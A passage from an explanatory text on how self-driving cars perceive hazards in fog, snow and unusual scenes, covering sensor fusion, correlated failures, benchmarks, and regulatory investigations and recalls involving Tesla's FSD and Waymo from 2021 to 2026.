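1. People label whole images as clean, fully obscured or mixed.
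2. A network learns to give high similarity scores to matching camera and lidar-radar features in clean images, and low scores in obscured ones.
3. These scores act as labels for individual pixels, and a small second network learns to predict them from the camera image alone.
4. The car multiplies the camera features $F$ by a weight that depends on the predicted reliability $R$, which runs from 0 to 1:

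$$F_{\text{new}}=F\,(0.2+0.8R)$$

This brought average precision with a fully obscured camera back to 59.0. With a partly obscured camera it reached 82.1, compared with 78.4 for lidar and radar alone. Letting the network learn the weights from detection errors, without the reliability labels, lowered overall accuracy. Park and colleagues don't yet apply the same check to the lidar and radar. The full system processes only about four frames a second, so a car at 30 mph travels about 3 metres between frames.

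### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose that thick fog blinds both in one scene in 10,000, and that these scenes are already included in each sensor's total. With $p=0.001$ for each sensor's miss rate and $c=0.0001$ for the shared cause, the rate at which both miss is

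$$c+(1-c)\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^2\approx 0.000101$$

This is about 100 times the rate expected if the sensors failed independently, and almost all of it comes from the fog. Improving either sensor in clear weather would hardly change the rate.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate how far a car would have to drive without error to show that it is safe. If the acceptable rate of fatal accidents is $p_{\text{tol}}$ per kilometre, driving $3/p_{\text{tol}}$ kilometres without one gives 95 per cent confidence that the car meets that rate. They estimate that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, so testing a perception system that has to be 20 times better would take about 15 billion kilometres. If the system had two independent parts and failed only when both did, each part could fail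 about once in 71,000 kilometres, and testing each for 260,000 kilometres would be enough.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which presents a safety model from the company Mobileye, relies on errors from different sensors being approximately independent to make testing practical. The paper acknowledges that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that their errors differ, since a camera may miss an object while a lidar reports one that isn't there. This is plausible for light rain or snow, but in thick fog a lidar can also miss real objects.

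Software can also create shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different designs and separate training data on simple recognition tasks, and found that even the most different ones had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.60. If $\rho$ is the correlation, the chance that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.001$ and $\rho=0.6$, both networks would miss about 600 objects in a million, so the second would catch only 40 per cent of the first one's misses. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits lowered the correlation, but not enough to provide the full benefit of independent errors. Training them to make different errors could remove the average correlation, but it also made each network less accurate. These were toy tasks, so 0.6 is not an estimate for real cameras and lidar. However, even the correlation of 0.1 in the fog example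 raised the rate at which both miss an object a hundredfold.

Splitting a car's sensors into separate channels makes one fault less likely to disable the whole system. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that if a system needs camera, radar and lidar together, mud on one lens can disable it, even though the sensors' views overlap. The paper proposes a second channel that can drive safely with only radar and lidar. This channel can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it is better suited to stopping safely than to finishing the journey.

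### Tests with synthetic and real weather

In 2023, Dong and colleagues created two standard sets of tests, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, by applying 27 kinds of corruption to KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used collections of recorded drives. Song and colleagues report results on nuScenes-C for a camera detector, a lidar detector and their system RoboDistill, which uses both camera and lidar. The table gives mean average precision out of 100, averaged over five strengths of each corruption.

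| Corruption | Cameras (BEVFormer) | Lidar (CenterPoint) | Both (RoboDistill) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 68.6 |

Song and colleagues had pretrained RoboDistill's image network on the same kinds of corruption used to test it, so its small losses do not show that it has solved bad weather. On KITTI-C, the system scored 86.8 in rain with this pretraining and 56.8 without it. The earlier experiments with image noise showed that success on a kind of corruption included in training is weak evidence about other kinds. The synthetic weather is also imperfect. BEVFormer lost no accuracy in simulated strong sunlight, although a low sun can erase part of a real photograph.

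RoboDistill did worse when the lidar lost part of its field of view, scoring 47.3. Results in RoboBEV also vary between conditions. In simulated darkness, BEVerse, a small camera network, kept only 13 per cent of its usual detection score, while the older DETR3D, which was less accurate on clean images, kept 66 per cent. *MSC-Bench* (2025) compared six camera-lidar detectors under 16 kinds of corruption, and CMT came first in 12 of them. CMT's designers had trained it with one sensor hidden at random, which may be part of the reason.

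Recordings from real weather avoid artificial fog and snow, but comparing results across weather conditions can mislead. On the recordings used by Park and colleagues, their best system scored 93.9 in fog and 82.0 in normal weather, even though fog doesn't make cars easier to see. *RADE-Net* (2026) attributes a similar pattern in radar results to differences in where the labelled cars were and how far away.

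In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors on lidar recordings from two winter datasets and found that they detected cars more accurately as snowfall increased. They then removed points that looked like falling snow. This raised average precision by 6.72 per cent on the dataset with heavier snow, so the flakes did impair detection, but accuracy still rose with snowfall. Cars in the snowiest recordings returned more lidar points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on the cars gave the laser a larger and more evenly reflecting surface. They haven't tested that explanation, but the result shows why a fair comparison of snowfall levels needs cars at similar distances with similar numbers of points.

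### Finding unfamiliar objects

A detector learns to find the kinds of object that people labelled in its training data. CODA, a dataset from 2022, contains 1,500 driving scenes with objects that ordinary driving datasets rarely include, such as dogs and pushchairs. On CODA, the average recall of standard detectors (the share of objects they found) was at most 12.8 per cent.

Anomaly segmentation looks for pixels that don't fit any known class. The simplest method takes a segmentation network's probabilities $p_k$ for each class and calculates

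$$a=1-\max_k p_k$$

If the network gives part of a lost tyre a probability of 0.35 for "road", 0.30 for "car" and less for everything else, the anomaly score is one minus the highest probability, or 0.65. But the edge between a road and a kerb can also have a high score, and a sofa may have a low one because the network gives "car" a high probability. Researchers therefore paste objects from other photographs into road scenes and train the network to give them high anomaly scores. This usually helps, although the network may learn to detect the pasted edges instead of unfamiliar objects.

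An occupancy network divides the car's surroundings into small blocks and predicts which are occupied, a simpler task than identifying objects. It can therefore detect a sofa in the road even if it has no category for sofas. Engineers can make the training labels from lidar points collected over several seconds, even if the finished network uses only cameras.

The network still has to detect the object. Xie and colleagues measured how well SurroundOcc, a camera-based occupancy network, separated full blocks of space from empty ones. The score is the number of blocks full in both the prediction and the true map, divided by the number full in either. It fell from 31.4 per cent on clean images to 24.8 in darkness and 18.3 in snow. The blocks can also be too coarse to capture low debris, and steam or a drifting plastic bag may fill them without being dangerous.

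False alarms limit how sensitive such a system can be. A system that checked ten frames a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one frame in 100,000 would raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If a real unfamiliar obstacle appeared once in 1,000 hours, the car would have about 360 false alarms for each real obstacle. Braking hard every time would be uncomfortable and could cause rear-end crashes. Uber had delayed emergency braking in its test cars for this reason.

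The car could wait until three frames in a row show the obstacle. This removes most random errors, but not errors caused by steam, which lasts for many frames, and it delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or about 6 metres at 70 mph. With a second sensor, the car could brake when either sensor detects an obstacle, which misses fewer obstacles but produces the false alarms of both. It could instead brake only when both detect one, which produces fewer false alarms but misses anything that either sensor misses.

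### Simulation and rare fleet data

Simulators such as CARLA, released in 2017, let engineers put a sofa on a motorway or a child behind a parked van without endangering anyone. They also provide exact labels, since the program already knows where every object is. Another method adds weather to real recordings. In 2018 Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to photographs of city streets using the distance $d$ to each point:

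$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $J$ is the original brightness and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. Distant objects therefore fade more than near ones, an effect that the simpler fog in ImageNet-C does not reproduce.

More accurate physics doesn't guarantee a realistic test. Yang and Bos note that lidar simulations usually model falling snow but leave out the snow lying on cars. The UK weather study found the effects of wet sensor windows hard to simulate, partly because it isn't known how wet a car's sensors are on the road. Weather also gets more attention than other faults. Possenti and colleagues responded with a program that can add 94 faults to recorded data, including hardware, software and alignment faults. So far they have shown examples of the damaged data but haven't measured how it affects detectors.

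Large fleets can find situations that nobody thought to simulate. If an event occurs once in a million kilometres, 100 test cars each driving 300 kilometres a day will encounter it about once a month, while a million customers' cars each driving 30 kilometres a day will encounter it 30 times a day. The cars can't upload everything they record, so engineers write triggers that save a short clip when, for example, the driver brakes hard or the camera and radar disagree. People or larger networks label the clips, and engineers add them to the training data. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described a system with more than 200 such triggers.

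Recording triggers work best when another signal reveals the mistake. If the software overlooks a sofa but the driver steers around it, the difference between the driver's path and the planned one can trigger a recording. If both camera and radar miss a pedestrian who steps back in time, there may be no signal to trigger one. Unlabelled clips can also be used for domain adaptation, but that doesn't help with events the fleet failed to record.

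### Vision-language models in rare situations

Some rare situations are hard to understand even when every object is visible. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, or a lorry may carry traffic lights that don't apply to anyone. Researchers have added vision-language models to driving systems, hoping that knowledge from web images and text will help in such cases.

In 2025 Waymo released a dataset to test driving in rare situations. Its 4,021 clips, each about 20 seconds long, show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving. A system receives the camera images and plans the car's path for the next five seconds, and its score depends on how people rated several possible paths. Poutine, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, won that year's competition with 7.99 out of 10. On a separate set of clips, the human driver's actual path scored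 8.13.

The result is promising, but it measures planning more than perception. A model can output a good path by following the car ahead without recognising what made that car move over. The recording also stays the same whatever path the model outputs, so a small error can't grow into a larger one as it might on the road.

DriveBench, also from 2025, tested whether such models use the images they are given. It put more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes to 12 vision-language models, with clean images, damaged images or no images. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question, especially when the images were damaged or missing. This is a serious problem in a car, because a fluent explanation can hide the fact that the model had no usable image. ObsDriveBench (2026) tests scene understanding in bad weather. It was made because most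 earlier research in this area covered only detection and segmentation, leaving the effect on reasoning largely unexamined.

### The argument for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car needs only cameras and good enough software. Roads are designed for sight, and neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them on many cars and record more rare events.

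Tesla began to remove radar from new cars in 2021. Karpathy argued that combining radar with the cameras made the system worse, because radar sometimes confused a bridge with a stopped vehicle and made the car brake unnecessarily. Results from Park and colleagues support the general point that a bad signal can lower accuracy. But in their tests the loss disappeared once the network learned when to ignore that signal, so the finding supports improving sensor fusion more than removing sensors.

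The sharpest part of a healthy human eye can separate about 60 details per degree. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, but the same number of pixels across a 30-degree view gives 128, so resolution doesn't fundamentally prevent cameras from seeing as sharply as people do. Cameras can also watch every direction at once. Glare and dirt are harder for cameras to handle. A driver can lower a sun visor or move her head, and a raindrop on the windscreen blocks little of her view because it is far from her eyes. The same drop on a camera's cover can hide much of the scene.

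Recognition is a larger gap between neural networks and human drivers. People can drive by sight alone, but a network that misreads an unusual object lacks their abilities. Lidar can partly make up for this because it detects that an object is there even if the network can't identify it. In the RoboBEV results on clean data, BEVFusion scored 35.6 with cameras alone and 68.5 with cameras and lidar. That comparison exaggerates the practical difference, since the benchmark rewards exact distances and a car often needs less precision to brake in time. Adding sensors also doesn't guarantee safety. In Tempe, Uber's lidar and radar detected the woman with the bicycle, but the software failed to predict her path.

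Drivers also compensate for poor sight by slowing down. If a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within 50 metres from a speed $v$ that satisfies

$$v+\frac{v^2}{10}=50$$

This gives 17.9 metres per second, or about 40 mph. A camera-only car can therefore drive more safely in fog by slowing down, provided it has reliable degradation detection, a check on whether its sensors can still see well enough. Adding radar may let a car go faster in the same fog or continue where a camera-only car would have to stop.

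People don't always slow down enough, and Germany alone had 3,046 road deaths in 2019. A company that wants its cars to be much safer than human drivers can't assume that human senses are sufficient. Cameras may be enough for a car that drives cautiously and stops when it can't see, but no experiment has shown that a camera-only car can match one with additional sensors in every condition. Crash records don't settle the question, because Tesla's camera-only cars and Waymo's cars with lidar and radar also differ in their software and in where they drive.

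## Failures of deployed driving systems, 2021 to 2026

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, while Waymo runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar. Both companies must report crashes and safety defects to US regulators, and these reports show how their systems fail on public roads. A failure can start at four stages: the sensors may not record a hazard, or the software may fail to recognise it in the sensor data, lose the information a few seconds later, or choose the wrong action despite having the information. In the cases that regulators have examined since 2024, Tesla's failures in poor visibility started with the sensors, while most of Waymo's failures started at later stages.

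### Tesla Vision and degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route through city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely entirely on cameras, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system checks whether the cameras' view is still clear enough and warns the driver if it isn't.

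A car needs this check because "no car ahead" means something different in fog. Let $q$ be the chance that there is a car ahead before the camera looks, and $m$ the share of such cars that the software misses. If it never reports a car that isn't there, the chance that one is present despite a report of an empty road is

$$P(\text{car}\mid\text{none reported})=\frac{q\,m}{q\,m+(1-q)}$$

Suppose the prior probability $q$ of a car ahead is 30 per cent. If the software misses 1 per cent of cars in clear air, there is still a 0.4 per cent chance of a car ahead when it reports none. If it misses 80 per cent in thick fog, that chance is 26 per cent. The planner can safely keep its speed only in the first case, and it needs degradation detection to distinguish the two cases.

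Detecting a camera failure is harder with cameras alone because the software must do it from the cameras' own images. A pale, featureless area in an image may be fog or an empty road under a white sky. If a radar detected a vehicle where the cameras showed nothing, that would be separate evidence that the cameras had failed.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in which FSD had been in use and visibility was poor. The count later rose to nine crashes, which happened in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

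In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, common conditions impaired the cameras' view of the road, and FSD either did not detect this or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert is of little use. Suppose that a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop is

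$$29\times1.5+\frac{29^2}{2\times7}\approx104\text{ metres}$$

The car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so if the alert comes any later, braking alone can't prevent the collision. A driver who has been looking away needs longer, because she first has to work out what the alert is about.

The fatal crash was on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it under NHTSA's crash-reporting order until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This finding is weak support for the update, since "affected" could mean only an earlier warning or a slower impact. It also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six crashes. When NHTSA published these findings in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released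 the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes are too few to calculate how risky FSD is in fog or glare, and the count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency also has no published figure for how far drivers have travelled using FSD in poor visibility, which it would need to compare the system with human drivers in the same conditions.

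On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. The first stage covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. Electrek reports that the second covers about 3.2 million, which includes every Tesla in the United States that has ever run FSD.

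### "Radar Saves Us"

During the first stage, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In July 2026 the agency demanded all the messages, test records and technical reports connected with it. The agency's letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes the document as apparently relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras alone. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, thinks it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. He is guessing from the title, which doesn't show whether the document is test results, a proposal or one engineer's opinion.

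In private messages that Electrek published, Elon Musk wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar had existed when Tesla made its decision, and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. He concluded that a car with cameras alone was more likely to be safe. Lambert replied that high-resolution car radars were already available. Testing the two positions against each other would require training and running the same software with and without a modern radar, which is why the test records matter.

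In April 2025 Tesla told investors that a technique it calls direct photon counting was a breakthrough that eliminated its cameras' loss of vision in glare. If the term means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, the idea is plausible. Processing a picture for human eyes discards small differences in very bright and very dark areas, and a network might use them to find the outline of a car against the sun. But raw readings can't restore detail in a pixel that has reached its maximum, or light that fog has scattered away. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

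In the same letter, NHTSA questions how well Tesla warned its drivers. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Softening a warning can make sense, because people learn to ignore one that sounds too often, but a driver watching the road may not notice a silent yellow message on a screen. NHTSA asks for any studies behind the decision. It also asks Tesla to justify public claims such as that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla says on its website that drivers must supervise the system, but a driver who believes the whiteout claim has less reason to take over in fog. The agency set 12 August 2026 as the deadline for Tesla's answers.

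### Unexpected braking

Cars can also brake for hazards that don't exist. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into sudden braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022, after 354 owners complained in nine months, and closed it in July 2026. Tesla had blamed radar for some false braking, but many of the cars under investigation were built after Tesla removed the radar, so switching to cameras alone did not end the problem.

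Missed hazards and false alarms are linked by the threshold at which the software reacts. Suppose that it gives every stretch of road a danger score. On an empty road the scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and when there is a real obstacle the mean rises to $\mu$. If the car brakes whenever the score exceeds $t$, then

$$\text{missed hazards}=\Phi(t-\mu),\qquad \text{false alarms}=1-\Phi(t)$$

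where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In clear air, let $\mu$ be 6. A threshold of 3 then gives 0.13 per cent of each kind of error. If fog halves $\mu$ to 3, the same threshold misses half of all obstacles. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 cuts the misses to 6.7 per cent, but false alarms also rise to 6.7 per cent, about 50 times as many as before.

No braking threshold works well in fog, because the scores for empty roads and real obstacles overlap too much. Engineers can reduce both false braking and missed hazards only by separating the scores better, with clearer images, better recognition or another sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any effect on the rate of missed hazards. An update that raised the threshold to reduce false braking could have made the cars less safe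 in fog.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so the software must handle every situation or stop safely. The company has issued eight recalls since 2024. A recall here is a formal admission of a safety defect, which Waymo usually corrects by sending new software to cars it owns. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* describes early cases.

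| Recall | Systems | What the cars did |
|---|---:|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a towed vehicle |
| Mid-2024 | More than 670 | Hit a wooden utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
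| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's signal |

Waymo's recalls have covered more cars over time mainly because its fleet has grown. Nearly all of its driverless cars run the same software, so each recall covers most or all of them, even if only a few were involved in an incident.

The barriers in the 2025 recall were ordinary objects. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with them between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had been investigating since May 2024 and said that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A chain across a driveway is thin enough to return only a few lidar points, so some of these collisions may have started with too little sensor data. The later recalls are clearer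 examples of failures in recognition, memory and action.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The failure was in the choice of action rather than in sensing or recognition.

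The depth of the water was probably uncertain, since a shallow puddle and a deep flood can have the same surface. A planner can still make a sensible decision by weighing the costs. If $p$ is the probability that the water is too deep, $C_{\text{flood}}$ the cost of driving into deep water and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop when

$$p\,C_{\text{flood}}>C_{\text{stop}}$$

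If losing control in deep water is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5 per cent. Slowing down is a poor compromise because the car still enters water of the same depth. But stopping also has risks, particularly on a fast road, where another car may hit the stationary one from behind. The recall covers only higher-speed roads, where this conflict is sharpest.

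On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy did not change how the software assesses water. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is quick and fairly dependable, but it works only if someone can predict where floods will occur. In May, Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

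### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. Its first reported series of failures in freeway work zones was in Phoenix, Arizona. On 11 April 2026 one car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned work zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars handled closures.

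On 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the work zone in some cases and had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards in others. A planner that compares possible paths might, for example, treat a slow lorry ahead as a greater danger than a gap between two cones, a mistake that better cone detection would not correct. One passenger told CBS News that he had seen construction signs and flashing lights, and that the car sped up.

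Waymo stopped its freeway service again and began sending out new software on 16 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of work zones, give them a higher priority than other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help to cars that entered work zones by mistake. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, before the last cars received the software on 29 June.

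The failures resumed in the autumn. Waymo's recall filing, number 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. The company has not yet found a software remedy.

On 11 November, before the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from operating or testing them on freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" to the public. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents that led to the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a work zone on US Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate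 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. The company has suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too.

The second incident involved a traffic break, in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California, but he stayed behind the patrol car because the purpose of the weaving seemed obvious. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Its sensors almost certainly detected the patrol car, but its software apparently did not infer that the weaving applied to every lane, including the empty space beside the car.

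The June update may have reduced the rate of work-zone failures per closure, even though a second series of failures followed it. Waymo's freeway service had grown, and the number of closures its cars passed each week is unknown. But the update was supposed to handle closed lanes in general. Cones, signs, lorries and lane markings can be combined in many ways, and a network that has learned the arrangements from May may still misread those from October.

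### A traffic officer hidden from view

The other November recall, number 26E087, concerns a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The car-enthusiast site AutoSpies gives the most detailed account in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of him. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions until something hid him.

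The car had recognised the signal correctly, but the signal stopped influencing its behaviour once the officer was out of sight. A passing lorry hides an officer whether or not his order still applies, so losing sight of him is no evidence that the order has ended. The only reason to doubt it is the time that has passed. If officers hold a line of traffic for an average of 30 seconds, and are equally likely to release it at any moment, the probability that the order still holds after three seconds out of view is

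$$e^{-3/30}\approx0.90$$

A program that uses only the current view would in effect set this probability to zero. Uber's software had a related flaw in Tempe in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

Software that stores an officer's order also needs a rule for when the order ends, such as when there is a new signal or a clear view of the junction with no officer in it. Without such a rule, the car might keep waiting after the officer has left. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

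### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 more cases. In one of them, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

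Many of these cars had recognised the bus and had stopped or begun to stop. According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could therefore treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it on. This rule works well when a bus is trying to pull out, but here it led cars to drive past children getting on or off. Waymo said that its system for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout, and reported no injuries.

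The company said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Two weeks later, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, another car passed a bus in Austin that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute while students boarded. The NTSB is examining another case from 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the recall had worked, because most known incidents had happened after it.

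That fact is less damaging than it sounds, because the faulty software was on the road for about 11 weeks before Waymo replaced it, while nearly a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.6. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The later incidents do show that the first update was incomplete and that Waymo had declared the defect corrected too soon.

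### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own safety comparisons with human drivers. In May 2025 it claimed that its cars had 78 per cent fewer crashes with injuries over the same distance. By December it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt, and by September 2026 it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Waymo chooses the method and the human benchmark for these figures, so independent checks are important.

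The most detailed check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) had to account for unequal reporting. Until 2025, companies had to report any physical contact involving a driverless car, even a scrape in slow traffic, while human drivers in the United States leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Comparing all the reports about Waymo with police records of human crashes would make Waymo look much more dangerous than it is.

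The researchers started with 977 incidents involving automated cars of several companies, dated July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded those that happened off public roads, while a person was driving, or without a real crash, and two more that lacked descriptions, which left 736. All three researchers then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any remaining cases. They considered 22 per cent of the crashes definitely or possibly reportable.

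Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The lower rate of being hit from behind is evidence against frequent unexpected braking, since a car that often brakes for no reason should be hit this way more often.

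Waymo supplied its own mileage for the study, and deciding what a reasonable person would report is a matter of judgement. The human figures cover all vehicles at all hours, because the researchers couldn't separate the mileage by vehicle type or time of day. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a difference of 68 per cent. NPR reports that the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI reached similar conclusions from their own analyses. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars.

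No similar check exists here for Tesla's FSD, and one would be hard to interpret because a human driver supervises FSD and prevents some of its crashes. The resulting crash rate would measure the driver and the software together.

### How a low average can hide repeated failures

An overall crash rate can hide a high crash rate in unusual scenes, just as a classifier's overall accuracy can hide frequent errors in snow. The table gives a made-up example, in crashes per million miles, where 0.1 per cent of miles are in unusual scenes.

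| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary scenes (99.9 per cent of miles) | 4 | 1 |
| Unusual scenes (0.1 per cent of miles) | 10 | 100 |
| All miles | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The driverless cars crash 73 per cent less often than human drivers overall, although they are ten times as dangerous in unusual scenes. Their advantage comes from ordinary traffic, where, unlike people, they do not become tired, drunk or distracted. The low crash rate is therefore consistent with the record of recalls, and on these figures replacing human drivers would still prevent most crashes.

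Many failures also never enter the crash rate. None of the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision, so those miles count as safe. If one such entry in 500 ended with the car hitting a worker, 11 entries would carry about a 2 per cent chance of at least one such crash. If the fleet grew from 4,488 cars to 20,000 and the entries increased in proportion, there would be about 49 entries over the same 40 days, and the chance would rise to about 9 per cent. Regulators who waited for the crash rate to rise would learn of the problem only after someone had been hurt, so California has good reason to act on the entries themselves.

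The study's conditions also differ from those of the recent failures. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways between 2021 and 2024, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human figures. Their comparison therefore doesn't cover driving at 65 mph or beside a freeway work zone.

Cars that share software are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones will usually be followed by one who reads it correctly. Five Waymos made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did in the Bay Area on one day in May. Seven errors at one site affect an average no more than seven scattered across the country, but they are far more dangerous for the people working at that site. Shared software also makes errors easier to correct, because an update that works reaches the whole fleet within days or weeks.

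Deaths are too rare for the existing mileage to show whether self-driving cars do as well as human drivers. By the method of Gottschalk and colleagues described earlier, a company would have to drive about 750 million kilometres (470 million miles) without causing a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars match them. According to NPR, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding 2 million a week. At that pace it would have needed another three and a half years to reach 470 million miles, and its software would have changed many times by then.
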